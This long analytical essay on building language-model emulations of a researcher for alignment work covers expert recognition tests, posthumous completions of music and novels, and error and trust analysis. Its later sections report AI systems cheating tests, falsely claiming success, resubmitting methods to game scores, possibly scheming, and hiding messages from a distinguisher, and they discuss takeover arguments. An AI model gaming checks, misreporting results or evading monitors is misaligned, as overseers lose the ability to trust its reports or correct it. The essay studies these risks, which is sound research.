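Experts who read an emulation's work only have to recognise the person, which should be easier than predicting her. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports a test of recognition, the experiment described at the beginning, in which readers tried to pick out Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a GPT-3 model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 15 of Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. They asked Dennett and the model ten questions on subjects such as free will and the self. Dennett's answers were between 40 and 122 words long. The researchers cut the model's four answers to each question to about the same length as his, but did not select them for quality.

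| Readers | Number | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Members of the public with degrees | 98 | 24% |
| Guessing at random | | 20% |

Experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time, though the researchers had expected at least 80%. That low score makes the model look more convincing than it was, because each question included four of the model's answers and only one of Dennett's. The experts picked each of the model's answers about 12% of the time on average, a ratio of about 4.2 to 1 in favor of Dennett's. If that ratio held with only two answers to choose from, they would pick Dennett's about 81% of the time, compared with 50% if the model were a perfect copy.

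Some of the experts' success came from superficial clues. They did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model mostly used their surnames. On the other eight questions, the experts were right 44% of the time.

The experts did worst when asked to pick out Dennett's answer to whether we could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett had written that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts picked this answer, no more than we would expect from guessing. Eleven picked an answer from the model that some robots already have beliefs. Dennett's early work can suggest a similar view. He later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, because he does think we can attribute beliefs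 to chess computers, as very limited agents.

The experts who picked the model's answer may therefore have had a good idea of what Dennett would usually say, and been wrong only about what he wrote that day. We can't tell from the experiment, because he answered each question only once. If he had answered them again months later, the researchers could have checked whether the model's answers differed from his more than his own two sets differed from each other. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can collect a second set.

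Experts judge likeness by what a person has already written, so if the person would depart from it, an emulation that repeats the record can look more authentic than the original. The Dennett model reused his phrasing more than he did himself. Per thousand words, it used about 38 different five-word phrases that also appear in his work, compared with about 24 for Dennett. If Ruth would respond to a new kind of problem by giving up her usual approach, experts on her papers might prefer an emulation that kept to it.

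The experts were better at rejecting answers. Nine of the model's 40 answers were not chosen by any expert, and the experts gave these an average of 1.7 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett. One of them included the claim that you can't treat a dog badly, which the next sentence contradicted. Members of the public judged this answer less harshly, but they were asked only whether a real philosopher might have written it.

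GPT-3 is a very old model, so the experiment is better evidence about the judges than about what person-models can do. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also assumed that experts would have reliably identified the model in a long conversation. Dennett had written about the questions' subjects for decades, so his answers required little new thought. Gu and colleagues' later test was harder in this respect, because models had to describe how AI researchers would approach a new topic, and the models rarely succeeded.

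### How far to trust the witnesses

Suppose the alignment team thinks Ruth is equally likely to try a proof or an experiment, and her old colleague says she would try a proof. If he is as accurate as the medical proxies, his prediction raises the probability that she would try a proof from 50% to 68%. A second colleague who agrees would raise it to about 82% if their errors were independent. They probably aren't, because both have read the same papers and heard the same stories about her.

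The accuracy of Ruth's predictions about herself may depend on what she predicts. In the best case for the daffodil students' accuracy, everyone who said they wouldn't buy one was right, but a "yes" raised the probability of buying only from 43% to 52%. If researchers are similar, Ruth is more believable when she says that the problem would bore her than when she promises to work on it for six months. She is also the best person to ask about what an observer can't see, such as why she distrusts a method. Her colleagues are probably better at predicting what she would do, such as whether she would start an experiment she often talks about.

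The team can test its witnesses before relying on them. It could describe some of Ruth's unpublished projects to a colleague who has never heard of them, ask him how she approached each one, and see how often he is right. Ruth could predict how she would approach several small problems and then try them. The team would probably learn more from having Ruth spend an afternoon on the real problem than from interviewing her about it again, since the people in these studies went wrong by imagining situations they had not been in.

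But an afternoon's work shows only how Ruth would begin. Nobody in these studies had to predict months of someone's research, so the results give little support to a colleague who claims to know where she would have ended up. The team should take him more seriously if he says she would never have made a particular proposal, though he may be describing Ruth as he knew her before she worked on the problem.

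## How are completions of unfinished works judged?

Composers and writers sometimes die before finishing a work. Other people have completed many of these works, then argued for decades over whether the completions are faithful. Nobody can ask the author, so the arguments show what people accept as evidence when the original person left no answer.

| Work | What the author left | What others added |
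|---|---|---|
| Mozart's Requiem (1791) | One movement nearly complete, nine drafted for voices and bass, nothing in his hand for the last four | Süssmayr: most of the orchestration, three new movements, and a finale that reuses Mozart's opening |
| Mahler's Tenth Symphony (1910) | A continuous draft of all five movements | Cooke: much of the orchestration and some extra lines |
| Elgar's Third Symphony (1933) | 130 pages of sketches | Payne: much of the form, and whatever the sketches lacked |
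| Puccini's opera *Turandot* (1924) | Everything up to the final scene, and sketches for the rest | Alfano, and later Berio: an ending |
| Jordan's fantasy series *The Wheel of Time* (2007) | Notes and some scenes, including the last | Sanderson: most of three long novels |

### Was the music too good for Süssmayr?

Mozart died while he was writing a requiem for Count Walsegg, who wanted to present it as his own. Mozart's widow, Constanze, needed the fee, so she secretly looked for someone to finish it. Joseph Eybler orchestrated part of it, and Mozart's assistant Franz Xaver Süssmayr did most of the rest.

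Critics have attacked Süssmayr's completion of Mozart's Requiem since 1825. In *Requiem*, the foreword to his own completion, Levin lists faults he considers foreign to Mozart. Two lines in the Sanctus move in parallel fifths, which composers of the time avoided. The Hosanna fugue is clumsy and too short, and it begins in D major but returns in B-flat major, contrary to normal church practice. Süssmayr made similar mistakes when he completed one of Mozart's horn concertos. This suggests that he wrote the Sanctus, Benedictus and Agnus Dei himself, as he and Constanze both claimed.

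But Levin doubts that he did. These movements share themes with Mozart's part of the Requiem, and Süssmayr's own works have no such connections between movements. Constanze had given Süssmayr a "few scraps of music" along with the manuscript, and some may have contained Mozart's ideas. *Benedictus* (2022), a chapter of the composer Simon Andrews's study of the Requiem, argues that the ideas in that movement are so much better than Süssmayr's handling of them that Mozart probably sketched it. The editor Richard Maunder gave more weight to the technical faults, and left the Sanctus and Benedictus out of his edition.

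Both sides treat merit as evidence of authorship, which makes it hard to discover that Mozart wrote a weak passage or Süssmayr a good one. *Agnus Dei* (2022), another chapter of the study, quotes Maunder excusing some hidden octaves, a milder fault than parallel fifths, as "the lesser of two evils" in a passage he thought was Mozart's. A team could make the same mistake with Ruth's emulation by crediting her with every good idea and blaming the software for every bad one. It would then find the emulation faithful wherever it liked the results.

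The same chapter proposes asking whether the music falls within Mozart's known practices. This is a better test, but more than one solution can pass it. Levin kept the Hosanna fugue in one key by writing a new one in D major, modelled on Mozart's C minor Mass. Michael Ostrzyga, whose completion Bärenreiter's *Requiem* describes, thought Süssmayr's B-flat fugue was much better than Süssmayr's D major one, so he used the B-flat fugue both times and rewrote the start of the Sanctus in D minor to lead up to it. Both solutions respect Mozart's habits, but Mozart would have chosen at most one. Ostrzyga also supplies a D major alternative and lets the performers decide.

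### Sketches that turned up later

In 1962 the scholar Wolfgang Plath reported a sheet of Mozart's sketches that contains the beginning of a fugue on the word "Amen". Süssmayr had set that word to two chords at the end of the Lacrimosa. He may never have seen the sheet, or may have ignored it. Either way, it works rather like a held-out question, because people could compare his ending with something Mozart had written.

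The comparison counts against Süssmayr. The sheet also contains a sketch for another movement of the Requiem, the Rex tremendae, which the Mozarteum's *Sketch of the “Rex tremendae” measure 7ff* dates to 1791. The fugue's main tune is the Requiem's opening theme upside down. Levin adds that other composers of the time wrote Amen fugues at this point, and that including this one would make every major section of the Requiem end with a fugue.

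But H. C. Robbins Landon, another editor of the Requiem, argued that the Amen fugue belonged to a different mass. Bärenreiter points out that a sketch is preliminary and that Mozart might have dropped the fugue when he wrote out the score, so Ostrzyga made it optional. The sketch also doesn't show how the fugue continues. Maunder's version changes key, and Levin objects that Amen fugues of the period didn't.

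A sketch discovered later shows what an author considered, which may differ from what he would have kept. If Mozart kept three out of four of the ideas he sketched, even his own finished Requiem would have contradicted one sketch in four, so a single contradiction is fairly weak evidence against a completion.

Mahler's Tenth provides a more precise test. The musicologist Deryck Cooke had to decide whether the second violins play C sharp or C natural in one passage of the first movement. He thought the sources couldn't settle it and chose C sharp because it "sounded better". In *Tempo Relationships in the Adagio of Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (2025), Colin Matthews reports that the sketches have C naturals, including on a page that an archive released later. Matthews, who helped to edit Cooke's score and usually defends it, thinks the C sharp is almost certainly wrong.

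An author's latest manuscript can be wrong too, so an editor can't always trust it. In 1998 the conductor Justin Brown noticed a chord in the same movement that was unlike all the other accompanying chords, and Mahler's habits made him suspect a mistake. Two earlier sketches confirmed it. Mahler had written a C sharp in the bass in both, then misread his own handwriting and copied it into the orchestral draft as a B. Every published edition had repeated the mistake.

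The largest discovery of new sketches was the weakest test of Cooke's work. His first version, which the BBC broadcast in 1960, left out about five minutes of music where Mahler's draft seemed too thin. According to Grigorian's *Mahler*, which reprints a CD booklet, two scholars then found more than 40 pages of unpublished sketches among the papers of Mahler's widow, Alma. The critic Bayan Northcott writes that these filled the gaps in the second movement. Because Cooke had left those gaps open, there were no guesses of his to check against the new pages.

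### The draft or the finished work?

Cooke had an unusually complete draft. David Matthews explains in *Gustav Mahler* that the music sometimes thins to a single line but never stops, so Cooke didn't have to invent any passages from nothing. Cooke estimated that Mahler had written the whole melodic line and about 90% of the harmony and counterpoint.

But Mahler would probably have changed much of it. He made major revisions to a movement of his Ninth Symphony at the same stage, and David Matthews thinks Mahler might have done the same to the second movement of the Tenth. His brother Colin Matthews expects substantial revision even in the first movement, which most people regard as complete. A version that keeps everything in the draft is therefore faithful to what Mahler had written by the end of that summer, but may be quite different from the symphony he would have published.

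The draft also conflicts with Mahler's habits. In the third movement he wrote "da capo", an instruction to repeat the opening. Cooke repeated it exactly, although he knew that Mahler's other symphonies contain no literal repeat of this kind. To vary the repeat, he would have had to invent the changes himself. Other editors differed on how much to add. Joe Wheeler added as little as possible, while Clinton Carpenter put in quotations from every Mahler symphony.

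Cooke called his score "a performing version of the draft", because he thought only Mahler could complete the symphony. David Matthews, who with his brother helped Cooke make the orchestration more like Mahler's, noticed that the better they did this, the more likely audiences were to forget the label and hear the piece as Mahler's Tenth. The label didn't satisfy all the critics. *Mahler's Tenth Symphony* (2014) recounts that Erwin Ratz, the chief editor of Mahler's complete works, tried to prevent performances of anything beyond the first movement. Leonard Bernstein and several other conductors also refused to perform more than that movement.

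Süssmayr forged Mozart's signature on the first page of his score and dated it 1792, when Mozart was already dead. Scholars are still trying to work out who wrote what. Levin names Mozart's pupil Freystädtler as one of the people who orchestrated the Kyrie, but *Requiem aeternam* (2022) favours a more recent argument that the handwriting belongs to someone unknown. Unlike Süssmayr, Levin labels his own version openly, requiring programmes for concerts that use it to include the words "Completed by Robert D. Levin".

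### What did Payne's success prove?

Elgar asked people not to finish his Third Symphony. On his deathbed, he told his friend W. H. Reed, "Don't let anyone tinker with it" (Pappenheim, *Unfinished business*, 1997). Reed still published some of the sketches. According to the Elgar Society's *Symphony No 3* (2014), he added Elgar's instructions for playing them and remarks on where each belonged.

The composer Anthony Payne finished Elgar's Third Symphony in 1997, after Elgar's family had reluctantly agreed. Kennedy (2014), in *Elgar Payne Symphony No 3*, says the deciding factor was that the copyright would expire in 2004, leaving anyone free to tinker with the work. Payne had to decide much more than Cooke did. According to The Spectator (1998), most of the musical material existed but most of the forms didn't, so Payne had to infer them "by analogy or likelihood".

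Many people accepted the completed symphony because it was good. *Elgar/Payne* (2016), a review of a private first performance, asks why the world should go without such an experience. This is a reason to perform the symphony, but it doesn't show that Elgar would have written it.

Other admirers drew conclusions about Elgar himself. Many people had thought the sketches showed his powers were fading. Gramophone's *Elgar Symphony No 3* says that Payne's version proves otherwise, and LSO Live's *Symphony No 3 in C minor* says that its success has changed the story of Elgar's last years. Elgar wrote the themes, so they may well support this. But the skill in developing them into a symphony is partly Payne's, so it is weaker evidence of what Elgar could still do. Similarly, if Ruth's emulation solved a hard problem, the team couldn't conclude that Ruth would have solved it.

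A detailed label is useful here. The official title of Payne's completion is "the sketches for Symphony No 3 elaborated by Anthony Payne". Boosey & Hawkes' *Elgar-Payne Symphony No.3* describes a score that reproduces some of the sketches and includes Payne's commentary, so readers can judge some of Elgar's ideas separately from what Payne did with them.

### People who knew the author

Süssmayr knew Mozart. *Lacrymosa* (2025) quotes a 1799 letter in which Constanze says that the dying Mozart asked him to repeat a fugue if he had to finish the Requiem. Süssmayr did reuse the Kyrie fugue at the end, so he may have been following Mozart's instructions there. But the letter is the only clue to what Mozart told him about the later movements, and Süssmayr still wrote a clumsy fugue of his own despite knowing Mozart.

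Elgar's case is stronger evidence against relying on closeness to the composer. Reed had heard Elgar explain how the sketches fitted together, and he believed that nobody could complete the symphony. Payne, who was born two years after Elgar died, produced a version that persuaded many listeners. Reed may still have been right if he meant that nobody could recover the symphony Elgar intended.

Widows have often decided whether a completion could be performed. Mahler's widow, Alma, banned further performances of Deryck Cooke's version of the Tenth Symphony without having heard it, then lifted the ban after listening to a tape that moved her deeply. She knew Mahler far better than Cooke did, but she changed her mind because of the music, which any listener could have judged.

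Harriet McDougal, Robert Jordan's widow and editor, knew how he worked and what he had planned. She chose the novelist Brandon Sanderson to finish *The Wheel of Time*. Jordan had written the final scene, so Sanderson knew where the story had to end. Sanderson didn't try to copy Jordan's prose exactly, and he has since said that he got Mat, a main character, wrong at first. Both writers' names are on the covers. Readers could therefore accept the events as Jordan's while noticing that someone else wrote the sentences.

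### An AI-assisted Beethoven

Beethoven left only fragmentary sketches for a tenth symphony. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper assembled a first movement from them. In 2021 a team sponsored by Deutsche Telekom presented two more movements. An AI system trained on Beethoven's music had generated continuations of the sketches, and the composer Walter Werzowa chose among those continuations, so the movements reflect his taste as well as the system's output.

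Ahmed Elgammal, who led the AI work, reported that an audience including Beethoven experts heard some early results and couldn't tell where Beethoven's phrases ended and the system's began. At a later performance, only people who knew the sketches well could tell. Cooper, who heard a short excerpt during the project, said it didn't sound remotely like a convincing reconstruction of what Beethoven intended. The Beethoven biographer Jan Swafford found the finished music aimless.

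These reactions are compatible because the audience judged whether one phrase led naturally to the next, while Swafford asked whether the music had a direction. A research proposal could have the same weakness if every paragraph sounded like Ruth but nothing showed why she would have written the proposal. A test on short passages can't detect this, as was the case with the model of Daniel Dennett that misled experts on his work.

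### Proofs for Ramanujan's formulas

In mathematics, people can at least check whether the added part is correct. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan died in 1920 and left notebooks containing thousands of formulas, mostly without proofs. He did much of his work on a slate and copied down the results. Other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of the formulas and found a few to be false.

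Some of these proofs took a lot of work. In *Tenth order mock theta functions in Ramanujan's Lost Notebook*, Choi (1999) needed 73 pages to prove a few formulas from a bundle of papers found in 1976. Mock theta functions are infinite series that Ramanujan described in his last letter to the mathematician G. H. Hardy. In 2002 Sander Zwegers explained how they fit into a wider theory, using mathematics developed after Ramanujan's death.

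A valid proof shows that Ramanujan's formula is true, but not how he found it. If the proof depends on later mathematics, he must have found the formula another way. Someone who only needs the formula can ignore this, but someone who wants an emulation of Ramanujan to suggest new ones needs to know what made him write down these formulas and not others. If his working for one of them turned up, it could test a proposed route, as the Amen sketch tested Süssmayr's ending, but he wiped most of his working off the slate.

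### How much does an unfinished work settle?

Mahler had settled the order of events and the melody in every bar, so Cooke had fairly little room to go wrong. Suppose a symphony involves 100 decisions, the draft settles 90, and any competent composer would guess half of the rest correctly. That composer would match Mahler on 95 decisions without any special insight into him. Without a draft, the same composer would match him on 50. Successfully completing a detailed draft is therefore weak evidence that the person who completed it could predict Mahler's next symphony.

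Puccini's *Turandot* is closer to a hard research problem, because Puccini worked for years on the last scene, in which a princess who has had her suitors executed has to fall in love, and was never satisfied with it. He left only sketches of the scene when he died. Franco Alfano used them to write a loud, triumphant ending. The conductor Arturo Toscanini made him cut about a hundred bars, and at the premiere in 1926 stopped the performance where Puccini's finished score ended. Luciano Berio's ending, from 2001, draws on the same sketches but is quiet and doesn't hide his own modern style. Neither ending can be checked against the one Puccini would have written, and he might never have found one he liked.

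Ruth hasn't left even sketches for a problem she never faced. Her other papers show her habits, much as Mozart's other church music shows his, but they don't contain the beginning of her answer. The team could give the emulation the first half of a paper she finished and compare its second half with hers. This would test completion well, but the first half already contains her choice of question and method, which is most of what the team would want the emulation to supply on a new problem.

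Unlike a piece of music, a proof has to be valid and an experiment has to work, so a research problem rules out many continuations even if Ruth never wrote about it. But it rules them out for every researcher. If there is only one correct proof and both Ruth and the emulation would reach it, their agreement shows that the emulation can do mathematics but doesn't show whether it resembles her.

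## Which differences matter for alignment research?

How faithful an emulation has to be depends on what people want it for. The alignment team doesn't need to care if Ruth's emulation uses semicolons where she would use dashes, but it could matter a great deal if the emulation is slightly more willing than she is to call an AI system safe.

### Close enough for the purpose

Yudkowsky built this idea into a definition. Let *D* be a physical process, such as a brain, that would produce valuable information if it ran for long enough, and let *S*_*D* be a faster simulation of it. The simulation is adequate if using it for whatever we wanted *D* for gives nearly the same expected value. If *U* is the value of what happens as a result:

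|E[*U* if we use *S*_*D*] − E[*U* if we use *D*]| ≤ ε

E is the average over everything that might happen, and ε is a small tolerance.

An exact match is too strict a standard because the brain is almost certainly chaotic. Tiny differences grow, so even an excellent copy would soon have different thoughts from the original. Requiring the copy to preserve whatever the brain computes doesn't help much, because a brain can also be seen as computing whether its synapses have fired an odd or even number of times, and nobody wants to preserve that. Picking out the functions that matter is already a value judgment.

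Taken literally, the formula rejects an emulation that does much better research than Ruth. A team that only wants good research could instead require that the emulation be at most ε worse than her. By that standard, the robot that stacks blocks slowly is better than the one that imitates a person by knocking them over. But a stranger as good at research as Ruth would also pass, even without resembling her. Yudkowsky hoped for a separate notion of faithfulness that would exclude harmful changes without anyone having to identify them, even if it also excluded some harmless ones.

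### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a simulation gets each of a million neurons wrong by one unit. The errors typically add up to about 1,000 units if they are independent, but to 1,000,000 if they are all in the same direction. An error negligible in one neuron can therefore matter in a whole brain when every neuron shares it, as in Yudkowsky's example of slightly too much serotonin at every synapse.

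Yudkowsky wanted to test small pieces of brain, because comparing millions of complete simulated brains might mean creating millions of people and then killing them. But in his reply to Christiano's proposal for a distinguisher, he worried that such tests could miss differences that together give the copy an 80% chance of schizophrenia.

Ruth's emulation could lean consistently in one direction when it makes judgments. Over 100 judgments, independent errors of 10 points average out to about 1 point (10/√100), but a consistent lean of 3 points stays at 3. Suppose Ruth would rate the risk from an AI system at 22 out of 100, and the team rejects any system rated 20 or higher. If the emulation's ratings lean 3 points low, they would average about 19, and the team would not reject the system.

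| Emulation | One rating wrongly falls below 20 | Average of 100 ratings wrongly falls below 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of 10 points, no lean | 42% | 2% |
| Errors of 10 points, leans 3 points low | 54% | 84% |

Without the lean, averaging nearly removes the risk of approving the system. With the lean, averaging makes that mistake more likely.

Random errors aren't always harmless, though, because they cancel only if somebody averages them. If the team asks the emulation once and acts on the answer, the 10-point scatter does more damage than the 3-point lean.

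### Four jobs

An alignment team might give Ruth's emulation several kinds of work, and each needs different things from her.

| Job | What must carry over from Ruth | What may differ | What the team could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing ideas | Approaches that other people wouldn't try | Tone, and the number of bad ideas | Whether the ideas work, if a proof or experiment can show it |
| Criticizing plans | The flaws she would notice | Wording, and some unnecessary objections | How many deliberately planted flaws it finds |
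| Judging whether a system is safe | Her standard of evidence, and her willingness to say no | Style and originality | Its verdicts on systems whose faults the team already knows |
| Working for months unsupervised | Her honesty, when she drops an approach, and when she asks for help | The order of the work, and many small choices | Records of shorter projects, compared with hers |

When an emulation proposes ideas, how much error is tolerable depends mostly on how long each idea takes to check. If one idea in 100 is good and each takes an hour to check, the team spends 99 hours on the bad ones. If each takes a two-month experiment, the team spends more than 16 years on them, so the emulation must also reproduce Ruth's sense of what is worth trying.

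A critic is most useful if it notices what the team misses. Suppose the team catches 80% of the flaws in its plans. An emulation that catches the same 80% leaves 20% undiscovered, while one that catches only 60%, but independently of the team, leaves 8%. Extra objections waste some time, but the team can read the argument for each and dismiss the bad ones, whereas it can't correct an omission it doesn't know about.

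Of the four jobs, judging safety has the least room for error, so the team may well want to emulate Ruth on a rested day rather than a typical one. The job also requires combining many pieces of evidence, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains how that can go wrong. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent papers.

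Suppose the team initially thinks scheming is 50% likely, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Ten independent papers would reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 59,000. But if the team still sees a 10% chance, after reading them, that the shared assumption is false and the papers show nothing, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

If ten copies of Ruth read the papers, they would all have the same trouble because they share her blind spots. Their agreement becomes less informative as the copies become more faithful. For this job, the team would do better with emulations of several people who disagree about the assumption, preferably built on different models.

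In long unsupervised work, early mistakes can cause later ones. Cohen and colleagues describe a result that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose an imitator errs on a fraction ε of steps when it is in situations the person would get into. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation the person never met, where its training is no guide to the remaining steps. Over *T* steps, its errors could therefore reach

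*T*²ε

With 100 steps and one error per 1,000, the limit is 10 errors, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes. If the imitator can recover from mistakes, a better training method brings the limit down to *T*ε. The proof also assumes that the imitator can start again in an identical situation after each mistake. A research programme may not allow that, especially if a mistake uses up its money or a collaborator's patience.

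### Would an imitator try to take over?

An emulation could also be dangerous in itself, though Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced AI system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept everyone's extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to distinguish from one. An advanced imitator would probably be more accurate.

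Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal perfectly" is a simpler rule to learn than "achieve this goal as a human would", and the perfect way to achieve almost anything might be to seize control of the world first. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its data, and that no human in the data, however thorough, has ever taken over the world to be sure of finishing a task.

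In another scenario, part of the imitator has goals of its own. It imitates people well during training so that training won't change it, and pursues its goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training such a part would only approve the output of another part that does the imitating, so training should replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, and that some network designs complicate it. Their argument about human behaviour is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

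An emulation might have opportunities that nobody in the training data has had, such as running thousands of fast copies of itself. The record of a person's behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what she, or an imitator of her, would do with such opportunities. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*, a post in favour of emulating people, one reader noted that machine learning is notoriously bad at handling unfamiliar situations. The post's author replied that it is improving rapidly. Another reader expected that a copy of him running much faster than he does would quickly diverge from him.

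The argument also applies to imitators, which Cohen and Hutter contrast with systems trained to be as competent as possible. Developers train current language models in both ways, so the argument gives only partial reassurance about a person-model built on one. An emulation could also do great harm without trying to take over, for example by mistakenly approving a dangerous system, as a human might easily do.

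None of this requires fidelity to one person. The argument relies on something no human has done, so a good imitation of humans in general would work as well as one of Ruth. The choice of person matters because of the "very few" who would accept extinction. Suppose one person in 1,000 would do something terrible if given enough power. A system that imitated 1,000 people chosen at random would have a 63% chance of including at least one such person.

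The team can choose to emulate someone it trusts, such as Ruth, but if it has misjudged her, every copy will have the same fault. *A world of competing human emulations* favors emulating more than ten people, so that the others could band together against a dangerous one. That would work only if the others had enough combined power to stop it.

### Automated researchers who imitate nobody

Imitation also limits what an AI system can do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as the person it imitates, though it might still be useful as a research assistant. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that a model that predicts people could outperform anyone in its training data by predicting the work of better researchers who might exist in the future. It still couldn't outperform the best conceivable human.

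AI systems that don't emulate a particular person can already do some alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studying how a weak model can teach a stronger one. In seven days, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. The nine copies reached 97% after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000.

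Their best method also closed 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, but it made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic cautions that this early trial tested only one idea and used a simple scoring method.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later Anthropic study, used a larger human comparison. In it, automated researchers worked on ten failures of AI systems, such as deception and agreeing with a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw the scores. They continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

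For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the automated system, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't use scores to improve their ideas, and the automated result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. On deception, for example, there were only six human ideas. If both groups' ideas had the same average quality and spread, we would expect the best of 150 to beat the best of six by about 1.4 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues also say that stronger human researchers might have done better, and that the results may not carry over to research that benchmarks can't measure. They caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts,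 mostly resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

They also compared 30 fresh runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 that chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference to performance. If the real Ruth's ideas wouldn't help on a task like this, an emulation that supplies them probably wouldn't either.

She might still be useful for variety. In the earlier study, automated researchers without different starting points quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. But giving each one a vague suggestion was enough to prevent this, and that takes far less work than emulating nine people. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas will work. Evaluating ideas would then become a bigger bottleneck than producing them.

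### Research that is hard to check

Whether Ruth adds anything may therefore depend on whether people can evaluate the work without her. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a number, as the automated researchers' work did. Ordinary empirical science requires more interpretation, but experiments and predictions help settle disagreements. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as philosophy or an overall plan for making AI safe, only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith considers the human record on it fairly weak.

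He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. We usually do some of both. When a colleague gives us an argument that is hard to check, it helps to know that she tried to get it right and has been careful before. People often lack this kind of evidence about an AI system. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples.

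An AI system's fidelity to a particular person could supply some of the missing evidence for trusting it. Carlsmith imagines training a system on the work of a leading researcher called Bob until people trust it to act like Bob, even where they can't evaluate its output. Bob's track record would then be a reason to trust the system. Carlsmith calls it a very open question whether this would work, but thinks researchers could investigate it by studying how such systems behave.

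Ruth's most important traits for alignment research are her honesty about failure and her standard of proof. Her papers are poor evidence of her honesty about failure because they contain few of her failures. A person-model of her also runs on a language model that may itself tend to claim success. If the person-model wrote like Ruth but reported results like the underlying model, people would trust it more than they should.

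Another reason to name a person is that alignment researchers disagree about which existing research is good. Somebody has to decide which experts set the standard for "expert-level" conceptual work. If a team asks for Ruth's work instead, everyone at least knows whose judgment they are getting and can discount it if they think she is wrong.

### Can we value work that we can't judge?

To apply Yudkowsky's definition, we need to know how valuable the emulation's output is. We can often judge that for a proof or a benchmark score. But a team most wants Ruth's judgment on questions where nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, and "faithful enough for the purpose" doesn't seem to help there.

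Bowkis and colleagues show why this is a serious problem. They consider tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as using an experiment on one model to draw conclusions about a more powerful one. If people train an AI system to win their approval on such tasks, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. In most sciences, later experiments would expose many of these errors. But if the error is to call a dangerous system safe, people may deploy the system before anyone finds out.

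One reply is that we can sometimes limit the loss without knowing what anything is worth. Let *p* be Ruth's probabilities for each answer and *q* the emulation's. If all values lie between 0 and 100, then

difference in expected value ≤ 100 × ½ × sum of |*p* − *q*|

One emulation in the earlier example took approach D, which Ruth would never take, 10% of the time, and took A and B 5 percentage points less often each than she would. Half the sum of these differences is 10%, so using the emulation can lower the average value by at most 10 points, whatever the four approaches are worth. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee about extremely unlikely events also doesn't require anyone to say beforehand which events are dangerous.

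But we need Ruth's probabilities to calculate this limit, and we don't have them for a problem she never faced. The limit is also useless for whole texts. If the emulation has any verbal habit that gives it away, the difference between its distribution of texts and Ruth's is close to the maximum, and the formula allows a loss of nearly 100 points. Yudkowsky had a similar worry that an equally clever distinguisher might always find some difference, so that every simulation fails. The team could ignore wording and compare only the approaches, but that would require a value judgment that wording doesn't matter.

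A simulation can pass a distinguisher's test and still be a bad one. One participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky pointed out that it might hide a message in its output that no distinguisher could detect.

Another reply is to practise on questions whose answers somebody knows. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems that people solved after the AI system's training data ended. The team could give Ruth's emulation the evidence from a finished safety study, hide the outcome, and see whether it is overconfident in answering "safe". This would reveal a consistent reliance on familiar kinds of evidence. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that good performance on such substitutes doesn't show how well a system does on the real task.

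Carlsmith proposes starting with research that people can evaluate. Automated researchers could run many experiments on ways to check AI systems' work, and people could then use the best methods to evaluate conceptual research. This order is sensible, and the Anthropic studies suggest that the first stage is feasible, at least for problems whose solutions can be scored. It is much less certain that the resulting methods will be good enough for conceptual research.

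The team may also know which mistakes would be worse, even if it can't recognise the right answer. Wrongly approving a dangerous system could be catastrophic, while wrongly rejecting a safe one usually causes a delay. The team could therefore let the emulation veto a system but never approve one by itself. If the emulation is too cautious, the team loses some months, and it can ask Ruth, if she is available, whether she agrees with the objection. If the emulation is too lenient, the other safeguards still apply, as long as nobody relaxes them because the emulation didn't object.
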